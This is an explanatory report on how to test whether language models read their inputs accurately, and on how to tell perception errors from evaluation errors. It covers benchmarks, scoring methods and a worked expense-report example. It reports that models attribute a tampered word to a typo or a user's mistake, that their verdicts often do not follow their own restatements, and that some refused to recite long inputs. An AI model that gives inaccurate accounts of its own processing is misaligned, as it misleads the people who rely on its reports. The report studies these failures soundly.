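# Testing whether language models reproduce their inputs accurately, and telling perception errors from evaluation errors

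## Perception errors and evaluation errors

Companies and researchers now use large language models to judge material, for example to check an invoice against a policy or grade an essay. When a judgement is wrong, the model may have misread the material (a perception error) or read it correctly and judged it badly (an evaluation error). The main way to tell these apart is to have the model restate or list its input, check that restatement against the original, and compare the result with the verdict.

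Suppose an employee submits a forty-line expense report. Company policy forbids reimbursement for alcohol, and line 23 reads "minibar, two glasses of wine, $38". A model receives the policy and the report and answers "approved".

Several different failures can produce the word "approved". The model may have skipped line 23. It may have misread "wine" as "wifi", perhaps because the receipt was a blurred photograph. It may have read "wine" correctly but treated minibars as exempt from the ban. Or it may have concluded "reject" in its working but written "approved" in the last field of the form.

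Skipping the line and reading "wifi" for "wine" are **perception errors**, because the model does not take in the input correctly. ("Perception" here does not imply experience.) Exempting the minibar is an **evaluation error**, because the model has the relevant content right but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Writing "approved" after working out "reject" is an **output error**, because the model has the right content or verdict internally but writes it out incorrectly.

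The same problem arises with real documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from difficult documents, includes an election packet in which "short" ballots count toward a district's total but not toward its valid ballots. One system, Sol, overcounted valid ballots by 1,816 to 2,573 in every district. Another, Reducto, classified three unpaid order forms as paid. Reviewers could locate such mistakes from the returned values, but the values did not prove which definitions a system had read.

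It matters which error occurred because perception errors and evaluation errors need different fixes. A sharper scan or a shorter document may help a model that missed line 23, but rewriting the alcohol policy will not. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested one fix for perception errors on five models that accept images. For physics and geometry problems that a model had failed with the diagram in view, it replaced the diagram with a description written by a person. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the problems it had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7%. Most of Maverick's physics failures evidently had a cause other than misreading the diagram.

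Changing the task can be enough to correct an evaluation error. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) planted contradictions in US tax cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately in the same year. The models had to compute the tax, or return nothing if the facts did not settle it. On 108 such cases, the four most accurate models gave the answer that would have been correct without the contradiction 63–76% of the time, and abstained at most 15% of the time. When asked in a separate call only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. Letting the second call veto the first raised abstention to 70–83% across all six models in the study, and lowered accuracy on cases without contradictions by at most 5.1 percentage points.

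This may not be a pure evaluation error. The second call shows that the models can detect the contradiction, but not that they detected it while computing the tax, and the study recorded no intermediate working that would settle the question. The same doubt applies to any restatement that a model produces in a separate call.

Detecting output errors requires checking the final answer. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles whose answers are grids, describes a solution by Gemini 3 Pro in which part of a tower of cups is one cell too far to the right. Counting answers with such "typos" as correct raised scores noticeably for Gemini and human participants, and less for GPT. A model that makes this kind of error has probably already inferred the rule, so explaining the rule again would help little.

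### How input reaches a verdict

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into **tokens**, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number. A common word such as "strawberry" may be a single token. The model then receives one number instead of the letters and has to rely on spelling learned in training.

The **context window** is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including instructions, documents and the model's own output. If a document is too long to fit, the surrounding software has to cut or summarise it before the model reads it. A reader who sees only the output can't tell whether a missing line was lost at that stage or skipped by the model.

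Models combine information across positions by **attention**. For each position, the model compares a list of numbers (the query) with a corresponding list (the key) at every position available to it, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then mixes the information stored at those positions in proportion to the weights. Line 23 can therefore be in the window in full and still contribute almost nothing to the verdict if it receives little weight.

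At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the whole text so far becomes the input for the next step. Cetoli (2026) used this loop in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* to tamper with answers in progress. Whenever a model wrote "the", the program replaced it with a random word such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Ordinary misreadings also become part of the input, so once a model has written "wifi, $38" in its notes, it derives its verdict partly from those words.

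To process an image, a typical model cuts it into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that the model processes alongside the text tokens. If the encoder fails to preserve small print, the model can't recover it by reasoning over those numbers, although some systems can zoom in and encode part of the image again.

Many current models also write a **reasoning trace**, intermediate text that precedes the final answer. A trace often shows where a judgement went wrong, though it may not be a complete record of the computation. Writing one does not reliably correct a misreading. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined traces from open-weight models attempting interactive visual puzzles, focusing on attempts in which a wrong belief about the screenshot formed in the first steps. The later reasoning questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of these attempts, but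 had abandoned it by the end in only 7.5%. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that longer reasoning can make visual errors worse, and attributes this to "visual forgetting", in which the image influences the answer less as the text grows.

### Where the borders are hard to draw

Jaiswal and colleagues count identifying the entities in a diagram, their arrangement and the principles it depicts as perception, and working out how to combine them as reasoning. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) uses a narrower working definition of perception errors for images, which covers misidentified objects, wrong attributes such as colour or size, wrong spatial relations, miscounts and misread text.

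These definitions differ. If a model labels every force in a diagram correctly but gives a faulty scientific account of the system, Jaiswal and colleagues count that as a perception error, while this report counts it as an evaluation error. Their definition also affects the recovery figures above, because the human captions they used to grade perception covered explanations as well as objects and values. Some of Gemini's recovery may therefore have come from help with the physics.

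A paraphrase can be broadly accurate and still omit a detail the task requires. For example, "minibar drinks" is a fair summary of line 23 but useless for enforcing a ban on alcohol. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (2026), a demonstration in which a small model turns typed pizza orders into structured tickets, shows a ticket in which two pizzas have become one, with "small" listed as a topping. The ticket is well formed, so it passes a format check. The ticket alone doesn't show whether the model misread the number or read it correctly and wrote it down wrong. A faulty restatement is good evidence of a perception error, but the model can also make output errors when writing the restatement.

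Missing items in lists raise a similar problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a field that holds a value, a field explicitly marked as empty, and a field absent from the output. An absent field counts as an omission if the document contains a value, and a supplied value counts as a hallucination if the correct entry is "empty". For the expense report, "alcohol: none" is false, whereas a list that skips from line 22 to line 24 only leaves the wine out. If the instruction was to list the *relevant* lines, even that gap is ambiguous, because the model may have registered the wine and judged it irrelevant. That would be an evaluation error made during the reading step.

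A model can also notice something odd in its input and treat it as a typing mistake. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave models familiar puzzles with altered conditions. One prompt stated outright that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs), but a model dismissed the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Jang and colleagues call this "input distrust". It is an evaluation error, because the model took in the sentence and then discarded it.

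Their scoring follows the same logic. A second language model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each trace and judges whether the solver understood the conditions. Accuracy is then the share of correct answers among the attempts that pass. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on understood the conditions in 96% of attempts and solved 38% of those. With the mode off, it understood 84% and solved 74% of those. A plain accuracy score would have hidden that the mode with better comprehension gave worse answers. The separation of comprehension from solving depends on the second model's judgement of what counts as understanding.

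A model's explanation of an oddity is not fully reliable. For all 19 models in Cetoli's experiment, the tokens after a swap were less predictable on average than those in an untouched answer. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that two words had been swapped. Replies that commented on the strange word typically attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, none of which was the cause.

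Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has made an error at all. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes an arithmetic problem in which Alex's weight works out to 498 pounds, followed by a note that the dataset records it as 497. All three models in the example read the problem correctly and detected the mismatch. GPT-5.5 went with the note in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3, usually keeping to the calculation in the rest. Whether following the note is an evaluation error depends on which number the user meant to be authoritative, and the problem does not specify that.

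### Two precedents from research on people

Radiologists miss tumours that are plainly visible afterwards. To find out why, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes in 1978 as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. The misses fell into three types, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error the reader never looked at the nodule, in a recognition error the reader looked at it only briefly, and in a decision error the reader looked at it at length but still did not report it. In *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule counted as looking at it, and 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

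Search and recognition errors correspond roughly to perception errors in a model, and decision errors to evaluation errors. However, the split between recognition and decision errors depends heavily on the cut-off chosen for viewing time, and a long look suggests but doesn't prove that the reader recognised something. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that the proportions of these errors may be changing, since the classic data come from flat images and radiologists now often scroll through stacks of them.

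The other precedent relies on questions instead of recordings, and is closer to the tests that researchers now run on language models. In 1976 the reading educator M. A. Newman gave a 40-item mathematics test to 917 sixth-grade pupils in Melbourne, and published the analysis the following year. Clements (1980), in *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*, describes the procedure. Interviewers sat down with 124 of the weakest pupils and had them try each failed question again. They then made five requests, which Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research*, match to five stages:

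- read the question aloud (reading);
- say what it is asking (comprehension);
- say how to find the answer (transformation, meaning the choice of a method);
- work it out while explaining each step (process skills);
- write the answer down (encoding).

The interviewer assigned each error to the first stage at which the pupil failed. Of 3,002 errors, 13% were in reading, 22% in comprehension and 12% in transformation, so almost half arose before the pupil had begun to calculate. Another 26% were in process skills and 2% in encoding. The interviewer attributed the remaining 25% to carelessness or lack of motivation.

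Clements argues that a pupil's written answers alone support "little more than guesswork" about the cause of a mistake. Two boys in his own work, John and Charles, illustrate why the cause matters for teaching. Both scored 22 out of 36 on the same test. Six of John's fourteen errors arose in reading or comprehension, and four more in choosing a method. Charles had little difficulty with those steps, and his fourteen errors came from calculation and carelessness.

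According to Clements, the German mathematics educator Hendrik Radatz objected that the same error can come from different thought processes, so a definite hierarchy of causes seems impossible. Newman's rule of stopping at the first breakdown also leaves open whether a pupil who stumbled over a word could have done the arithmetic. D. P. Casey, another researcher in Melbourne, instead had interviewers note each mistake, correct it and let the pupil carry on. Pupils had made three or more errors in 38% of the wrong answers. By contrast, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* found in a human audit of 500 model failures that a single response rarely contained several types of error. The two findings need not conflict, since Casey's pupils worked on longer problems and had each mistake corrected before they went on, which allowed later weaknesses to show.

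## How a staged extraction test is built and scored

A staged extraction test has a language model restate the material in one request and judge it in another, just as Newman's interviewers had pupils read a question aloud before solving it. Unlike a pupil, who remembers having read the question, a model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the tester can run the two requests independently.

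### The procedure

Suppose the forty-line expense reports arrive as scans, and the policy bans alcohol. A test could run as follows.

1. Generate the reports with a program, and store the full text and correct verdict of each one before any model sees it.
2. Number the lines, so that a missing line leaves a visible gap.
3. Fill the lines with values that a model can't guess, such as "$38.17" instead of "$40.00".
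4. Ask the model to restate the report, without showing it the policy or asking for a verdict.
5. In a new conversation, show it the report and the policy and ask for a verdict.
6. In a third conversation, replace the scan with a supplied transcript (here, a correct typed copy) and ask for the verdict again.
7. Repeat this over many reports, and several times on some of them.
8. Switch off code tools, and keep all other settings the same throughout.

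The restatement prompt can be short:

> Copy every line of this expense report in order, with its number, description and amount exactly as they appear. Do not correct, summarise or comment on anything. Output only the lines.

The judging prompt says nothing about copying:

> Here are an expense policy and an expense report. Decide whether the policy allows every expense in the report. End with a line that contains only "approve" or "reject".

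For the supplied transcript, the wording changes as little as possible:

> Here are an expense policy and a typed transcript of an expense report. The transcript is complete and correct. Decide whether the policy allows every expense in it. End with a line that contains only "approve" or "reject".

The restatement prompt leaves out the policy because a model given the policy may omit lines that appear unrelated to it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, took a similar precaution with visual puzzles whose rule can be found only by comparing several images. They had a model describe each image separately, so that no description could contain a hint about the rule. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, let the model see the task while copying. For maths problems, they prompted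 it to recite the problem and the question word for word and then answer. They took their accuracy figures from separate calls that did not ask for recitation.

Supplying a transcript makes most sense when the original is hard to read. If the original were already typed text, a perfect transcript would be identical to it, so supplying one would change nothing. The tester could instead supply only the relevant lines, but by choosing them the tester would do part of the model's judging.

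Unpredictable values stop a model from scoring well by guessing, but they also make copying easier, because a short stretch of characters usually occurs only once in random text. A model can find its place by matching what it has just written against the source, and then continue from there. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Under Repetition* that this method fails when content recurs, as in an expense report with five identical taxi fares. A test made only of random values would miss such failures.

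In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string was 1,000 letters long, then flipped each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. A model that only continues the pattern gets the flipped letters wrong. In another test, on strings of two symbols, they chose the symbols for each model so that every symbol was exactly one token. Guo and colleagues used ordinary letters, and one common tokenizer turns a run of 300 b's into 75 tokens of four letters each, so a copying failure in their test could partly reflect the difficulty of tracking letters inside tokens.

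The number of trials limits how precise a score can be. Guo and colleagues used 50 strings per model for each length and condition, as did Wen and colleagues. With 50 trials, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Repeating the same report shows whether an error is consistent. If a model drops line 23 in all ten restatements, it has a stable problem with that line, whereas one omission in ten looks like a lapse. Many testers set the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) to zero, which makes repeats nearly identical. In that case, testing new reports is more informative than repeating old ones.

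Code tools must be off because a model can copy a file with a one-line program, and the score would then measure the program. Reasoning settings can also affect the score, since a model may draft and check its copy in the reasoning trace. Wen and colleagues disabled reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, while Guo and colleagues tested both Gemini and GPT-5.5 at two settings. The output limit must leave room for the whole restatement, because a reply cut off at the limit looks like one in which the model skipped the last lines. Guo and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens for strings of at most 3,000 characters.

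### Scoring the restatement

Before scoring, the tester must decide which differences to ignore. In a task that asked for a list of numbers in Python format, Wen and colleagues extracted the numbers from the reply and compared only those, so a missing bracket did not count as a copying error. Guo and colleagues removed quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases. If several candidate lines remained, they took the one closest in length to the correct answer. This rule slightly favours the model, since it uses the answer key to decide which line to score.

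**Exact match** scores a restatement 1 if it matches the source completely and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues chose this strict measure to rule out even partial misreading as the cause of wrong answers. The drawback is that a longer document can score lower even when the model reads each line just as well. If a model copies each line correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it copies *n* lines without error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per line, that is 67% for a forty-line report and 37% for a hundred-line report.

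**Edit distance** measures how far off a faulty restatement is. It is the smallest number of omissions, insertions and substitutions that turn the source into the restatement. To compute it, let *D(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* items of the source and the first *j* items of the restatement. Then *D(i, 0) = i*, *D(0, j) = j*, and

*D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }*

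where *c* is 0 if source item *i* equals restated item *j*, and 1 if it doesn't. The three terms stand for omitting an item, inserting one, and matching or substituting one.

Suppose a report contains the amounts 14, 9, 9, 38 and 52, and the model writes 14, 9, 38, 52. A comparison position by position finds three errors, because everything after the gap has shifted. The edit distance is 1, which better describes the single omission. Dividing that distance by the five source items gives an error rate of 20%.

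Tracing the optimal path back through the table of *D* values also gives separate counts of omissions, insertions and substitutions, which affect the verdict differently. Omitting the wine or writing "wifi" in its place hides a violation, while inserting wine that wasn't in the input creates a false one. A line count would miss the substitution because the number of lines stays the same.

Sometimes several routes tie for the fewest edits. In the example above, nobody can tell which of the two nines the model left out. Line numbers would settle this if the model copied them faithfully. But if it skips line 23 of 40 and renumbers the rest, a program that matches lines by number will report 17 substitutions and one omission. It is safer to align the lines by content first and check the numbers afterwards.

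When the model lists selected items instead of copying everything, **precision** and **recall** are more suitable. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model listed. If a report contains five alcoholic drinks and the model lists six items, four of them correct, precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 73%. Omissions lower recall, insertions lower precision, and substitutions lower both. Recall matters more for enforcing a ban on alcohol, because a missed drink can lead to a wrong approval.

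All these measures treat every item alike, but a miscopied taxi fare on line 7 can't explain a mistake about wine on line 23. The lines that decide the verdict are therefore worth scoring separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a model processes 100 reports. It restates 80 of them correctly, by exact match, and gives 30 wrong verdicts. Because the tester has both results for every report, the two can be set against each other:

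| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct restatement | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Faulty restatement | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model misjudged 20% of the reports it restated correctly and 70% of those it restated wrongly, so misreading and misjudging are clearly correlated. Under a simple classification, the 16 wrong verdicts that followed a correct restatement would count as evaluation errors and the other 14 as perception errors.

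The model also reached the right verdict on six reports that it had restated wrongly. The misread line may have been irrelevant, the model may have been right by chance, or it may have corrected the misreading. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026), which tests models on judging where things are in a scene, describes such a correction. The perception stage reported the wrong position because the target was partly hidden, but the reasoning stage used the surrounding context to override it.

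Now the tester supplies correct transcripts of all 100 reports, and wrong verdicts fall from 30 to 22. The model still misjudges the 16 reports it had restated correctly. It also still misjudges 6 of the 14 reports it had misread and misjudged, perhaps because it would have exempted minibars from the ban in any case. Correcting the reading therefore removes only 8 of the 14 errors that had been attributed to perception.

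The gap arises because common labelling rules count a failure as a perception error if it began with a misreading, even if something else went wrong later. *Seeing with You* (2026) includes a labelling prompt that assigns mistakes resulting from a misreading to perception even if the reasoning also fails. Wang and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When they added written descriptions of the images to one set of puzzles, perception errors in a sample of 50 fell from 39 to 24, but total errors fell only from 44 to 37. Reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 because the model now failed at a later step on some puzzles it had previously misread.

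In the expense example, 14 wrong verdicts came with a misreading, but better reading would prevent only 8 of them. A company deciding whether to pay for sharper scans needs the second figure, which it can't get from the table alone. Applying the 20% error rate of the correctly restated reports to all 100 would predict 20 wrong verdicts with perfect reading. The true number is 22, because the model would still misjudge 6 of the 20 misread reports, or 30%. Reports that are hard to read may also be hard to judge.

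The example assumes that a transcript never turns a right verdict into a wrong one. A drop of eight wrong verdicts could also mean that ten were corrected and two right ones became wrong. Testers should therefore compare the verdicts report by report and give both numbers.

Often a publication gives only totals, such as "80% restated correctly, 30% judged wrongly", without saying how the two overlap. The totals still imply a minimum number of wrong verdicts after a correct restatement:

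*P(wrong and restated correctly) ≥ P(wrong) + P(restated correctly) − 1*

This holds because the probability that at least one of the two things happens can't exceed 1. In the example, the minimum is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10. Out of 100 reports, the model gave 30 wrong verdicts and 20 faulty restatements, so at least 10 of the wrong verdicts were on reports it restated correctly. The true share is 0.16.

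The bound is cautious, and it is useless when the two probabilities add up to 1 or less. For example, the same formula for wrong verdicts after a *faulty* restatement gives 0.30 + 0.20 − 1, which is negative. The totals alone therefore can't rule out that no misread report was misjudged, although 14 were. The upper limit on wrong verdicts after a correct restatement is the smaller of the two totals, here 0.30. From the totals alone, the share of reports with a correct restatement but a wrong verdict could be anywhere between 10% and 30%.

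### Four limits on inference

Asking a model to restate its input can change the performance that the tester is trying to explain. In *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), repeating the original question in the last turn of a longer conversation raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 81.76% to 95.20% on 1,250 items, correcting 180 answers and making 12 correct ones wrong. Du and colleagues use recitation to improve performance on long inputs. They have the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. If a model restates an expense report and judges it in the same conversation, its verdict may therefore be better than in ordinary use, because the tester has made the task easier.

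Separate conversations avoid this problem, but a correct restatement in one doesn't prove that the model read the report correctly in the other. The model has to reproduce every line to copy a report, but it can judge the report without writing down line 23, and may give that line almost no weight. Some of the 16 "evaluation errors" in the worked example could therefore be perception errors that occurred only during judging.

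Repeated samples reduce this doubt but don't remove it. If the wine appears in all 20 restatements of a report, a random lapse is unlikely to explain the wrong verdict, but the instruction to restate the report still differs from the instruction to judge it. Supplying a transcript doesn't fully remove the doubt either, because a model can also skip a line of clean text.

A faulty restatement may also be an output error. When Guo and colleagues had Qwen3.5 copy 300 identical letters, some copies ran far too long and others stopped early. In the overlong copy they print, the model repeated the right letter but failed to stop. It seems more likely to have lost its place while writing than to have misread the letter, although the copy alone can't rule out that it misjudged the length of the source. Qwen3.5 also returned 112 empty replies, all on repetitive strings. An empty reply gives no evidence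 of what the model took in, but exact match scores it zero, the same as a garbled copy. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation in closed models, partly because these sometimes refused to recite long inputs. A test should count refusals and empty replies separately from faulty copies.

A short question, such as "What is the description on line 23?", can help identify output errors. If the model omitted the line from its copy but answers "two glasses of wine", it probably read the line and left it out when writing the copy. However, the answer again comes from a separate request, and the question may direct the model to a line it would otherwise have skipped.

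For verdicts, the tester can compare the model's reasoning with its final answer. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) does this for translations. Its auditing prompt checks separately for statements in the reasoning trace that the source sentence doesn't support and for decisions in the trace that the final translation doesn't follow. Applied to expense reports, the second check would catch cases where the reasoning reaches "reject" but the final answer is "approve".

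Finally, the verdict may not depend on the restatement, even when both appear in the same answer. Du and colleagues show a model's answer to a small algebra problem followed by 25,000 spaces. The model correctly restated that x₁ is 100 and that x₂ equals x₁, and concluded that x₂ is also 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x₂. A verdict can also be correct without depending on the restatement. In the essay-grading system that Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) present in *AutoSCORE*, for instance, the step that assigns the score receives the original essay as well as the extracted items.

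The tester can check whether the verdict depends on the restatement by altering the restatement and asking for a verdict based on the altered version. In the expense report example, the tester would replace "two glasses of wine" with "two bottles of water" in the model's restatement and leave everything else unchanged. If the wine was the only violation and the verdict depends on the restatement, the verdict should change from "reject" to "approve".

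In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues ran this kind of check on 12 models and four tasks. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false. The weights of the true items determine the score, so flipping one item implies a definite new score. Here *m* is the model's list, *y* is its decision and *C(m)* is the decision the list implies, while *m\** and *y\** are the edited list and the new decision. The researchers first measured how often *y = C(m)*, meaning the model's decision matched its own list. They then measured how often both *y = C(m)* and *y\* = C(m\*)* held, meaning the new decision also matched the edited list.

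On three of the four tasks, the second figure was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first. In fact-checking, for example, models agreed with their own lists in about 72% of cases, but both agreed with them and followed the edit in only about 49%. The models could also reach 82% accuracy on this task without writing a list, so they had another way to get the answer. Agreement between a restatement and a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the model based the verdict on the restatement.

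Somov and colleagues found that models followed an edit more often when it changed a correct list than when it repaired an incorrect one. A tester who only plants errors may therefore overestimate how much a corrected restatement would help, so a test should include both kinds of edit.

A model may also fail to follow an edit because it can't work out what the edited list implies. When models could pass the list to an external tool that computed the decision, most of the gap disappeared. Faulty calculation may therefore explain part of the gap, although the tool also prevented models from answering in any other way.

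A model relies more on its own text when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They did not ask again in a new turn because the model could then have solved the question afresh. The model either ignored the altered step, corrected it openly or followed it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed it in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The mathematics set used different types of alteration from the other two, but the rate still rose to 64.5% on harder arithmetic when only numbers were changed. A check on easy reports may therefore show little dependence even if the model relies heavily on its restatement of difficult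 ones.

Two human annotators agreed in all 500 sampled cases on whether the model had followed the altered step to a wrong answer. In the remaining cases, it was much less clear whether the model had ignored or corrected the step. The share labeled as silently ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the instructions for the language model that assigned the labels.

Ignoring an altered restatement isn't necessarily a fault. A model that still has the scan and answers "reject" despite the "two bottles of water" may have reread the scan and relied on it instead of the text. Repeating the check without the scan helps to show whether it did. If the verdict changes only when the scan is absent, the model can judge from the restatement but does not rely on it while the scan is available.

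## Copying, counting and omission tests on text

In the simplest tests of restatement, researchers give a model a string or a list and ask for an exact copy, a count of the items, or the lines that someone has deleted. They don't ask the model to evaluate the text. A short program can do any of these tasks perfectly, so a wrong answer is easy to spot and can't be explained as a difference of opinion.

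### Copying strings

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues ran two copying tasks on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. Every input fitted well within the models' context windows.

The first task uses strings of only two symbols, which a program generates in two ways. In the lopsided strings, each symbol is an "a" with probability 95% and a "b" otherwise, so about 77% of all five-letter stretches read "aaaaa". To build the other strings, the program starts with one random symbol, then repeatedly writes out the current string, a random symbol, and the current string again. For example, "0" might become "010", then "0100010", then "010001010100010". Long passages recur throughout these strings, often with a different symbol after them. The strings range from 128 to 4,095 symbols in five bands of length, with 50 strings in each band.

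In the second task, which is closer to office work, the model has to rewrite comma-separated numbers as a Python list. The numbers are simulated measurements from a physical experiment, such as the swing of a pendulum, rounded to two decimal places. A cycle of 2 to 10 values repeats until the list contains 200, 300, 400 or 500 numbers. Wen and colleagues used 50 lists of each length.

All five models failed on a large share of the inputs in both tasks. Accuracy fell as inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

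Length was not the only cause of copying errors. In their test with repeated blocks and randomly flipped letters, every string was 1,000 letters long, but GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact. With four-letter blocks, flipping 2% of the letters leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and flipping 25% leaves about 32%. An added chance of error at each flipped letter would not explain this result, because the 2% strings contain about 20 flipped letters and the 25% strings about 250.

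Training on the task helped mainly at the lengths used in training. Wen and colleagues trained a conventional model with 1.4 billion parameters to copy lopsided strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. It correctly copied 99.6% of these strings at that length, 26.8% at twice that length and none at four times that length. At 1,000 symbols, it correctly copied only 21.6% of the doubling strings, which it had not been trained on.

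Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition more directly. They used strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. At each length, some strings were fully random, some consisted of blocks of a repeated letter, averaging about 100 letters each, and some repeated a single letter throughout. The models copied the random strings almost flawlessly, but on the repetitive ones they often wrote far too many letters or stopped early.

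Qwen3.5 also gave more empty replies as the strings became more repetitive, with 43 on the 250 block strings and 69 on the 250 single-letter strings. A person would find the single-letter strings easiest to pass on, since "3,000 b's" describes one completely. They are no easier for a model that copies by matching recent text, because every point in the string looks the same.

The two papers' findings on repetition are consistent, but only Guo and colleagues tested the commercial models on random strings for comparison. The low scores on Wen and colleagues' tasks therefore don't show that these models copy ordinary text badly.

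Both papers kept reasoning off or low for several models, which further limits their results. Guo and colleagues never set reasoning above medium, and Wen and colleagues did not report the setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude. Neither paper shows how well the models copy when they can draft and check at length. Both tested the GPT-5.5 generation, and later models may do better.

### Copying numbers into code

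Repetition can't explain every failure. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open-weight models lists of 100, 300 or 500 unrelated numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write Python code containing every number exactly. One prompt asked for a separate variable for each number, and the other also asked for code to add them up. The researchers ran each prompt 1,100 times at each list length.

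With 100 numbers, 44% of the runs under the first prompt and 39% under the second contained every number. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers did. The average share of numbers present fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500.

Model size did not predict success. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, reproduced all 100 numbers in 94.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, never did. The largest version of gpt-oss, with 120 billion, was perfect at 100 numbers in every run, but its best run at 500 numbers contained 271.

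Haque and colleagues' checking program searched the code for the exact text of each number, so a rounded number counted as missing, while numbers in the wrong order or written twice still passed. The check also didn't show why a number was missing. At 500 numbers, 56.5% of runs contained none of the expected numbers, which could mean a refusal, a change of format or a complete breakdown. The best runs of the two strongest models stopped at 259 and 271 numbers, which suggests a limit on output length. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs, so they could not rule out such a limit.

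They also offer a general argument for why long copies fail, which applies the exact-match formula *pⁿ* to tokens instead of lines. If a model writes each token correctly with probability 1 − *ε*, independently of the others, it copies *T* tokens perfectly with probability (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. Because a document has many more tokens than lines, a small difference in accuracy per token becomes a large difference over a long text:

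| Accuracy per token | Perfect copies of 1,000 tokens | Perfect copies of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 95% |

If a model copies half of all 1,000-token texts perfectly, its accuracy is about 99.93% per token. Its exact-match score of 50% would look poor, even though it would get fewer than one token in a thousand wrong.

Compounding alone doesn't explain the results for gpt-oss-120b. Across roughly 200 runs with 100 numbers each, it reproduced about 20,000 numbers without missing one. Even if its true miss rate were one in 5,000, it would have copied about 94% of the 300-number lists perfectly had that rate stayed the same. Instead it copied none perfectly and left out 26% of the numbers on average. Either its accuracy per number fell as the list grew, or something else, such as an output limit, cut the copy short.

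Errors are also not independent in practice, since one slip can lead to others. When errors cluster in a few bad copies, more copies are perfect than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy. Errors clustered this way in the runs of gpt-oss-20b with 300 numbers. The median run contained 214 of the numbers, but a quarter of the runs contained none.

### Counting items

Counting a list requires less output than copying it, but the model still has to register every item. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests whether counting accuracy depends on what the items are. Its benchmark, WhatCounts, uses lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, with the items separated by vertical bars. The lists contain no duplicates, and the model has to count every item.

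The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst categories was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. All four models date from 2025 or slightly earlier.

The smaller gaps may be partly noise. The published figures are multiples of 1.25 points, which implies 80 lists per category. At an accuracy of around 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst of six categories that size. Chance is a poor explanation for o3's 41-point gap. Ríos-García and colleagues also report that models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps. That may be partly because a model that miscounts nearly every list scores close to zero in every category, which keeps its gap small.

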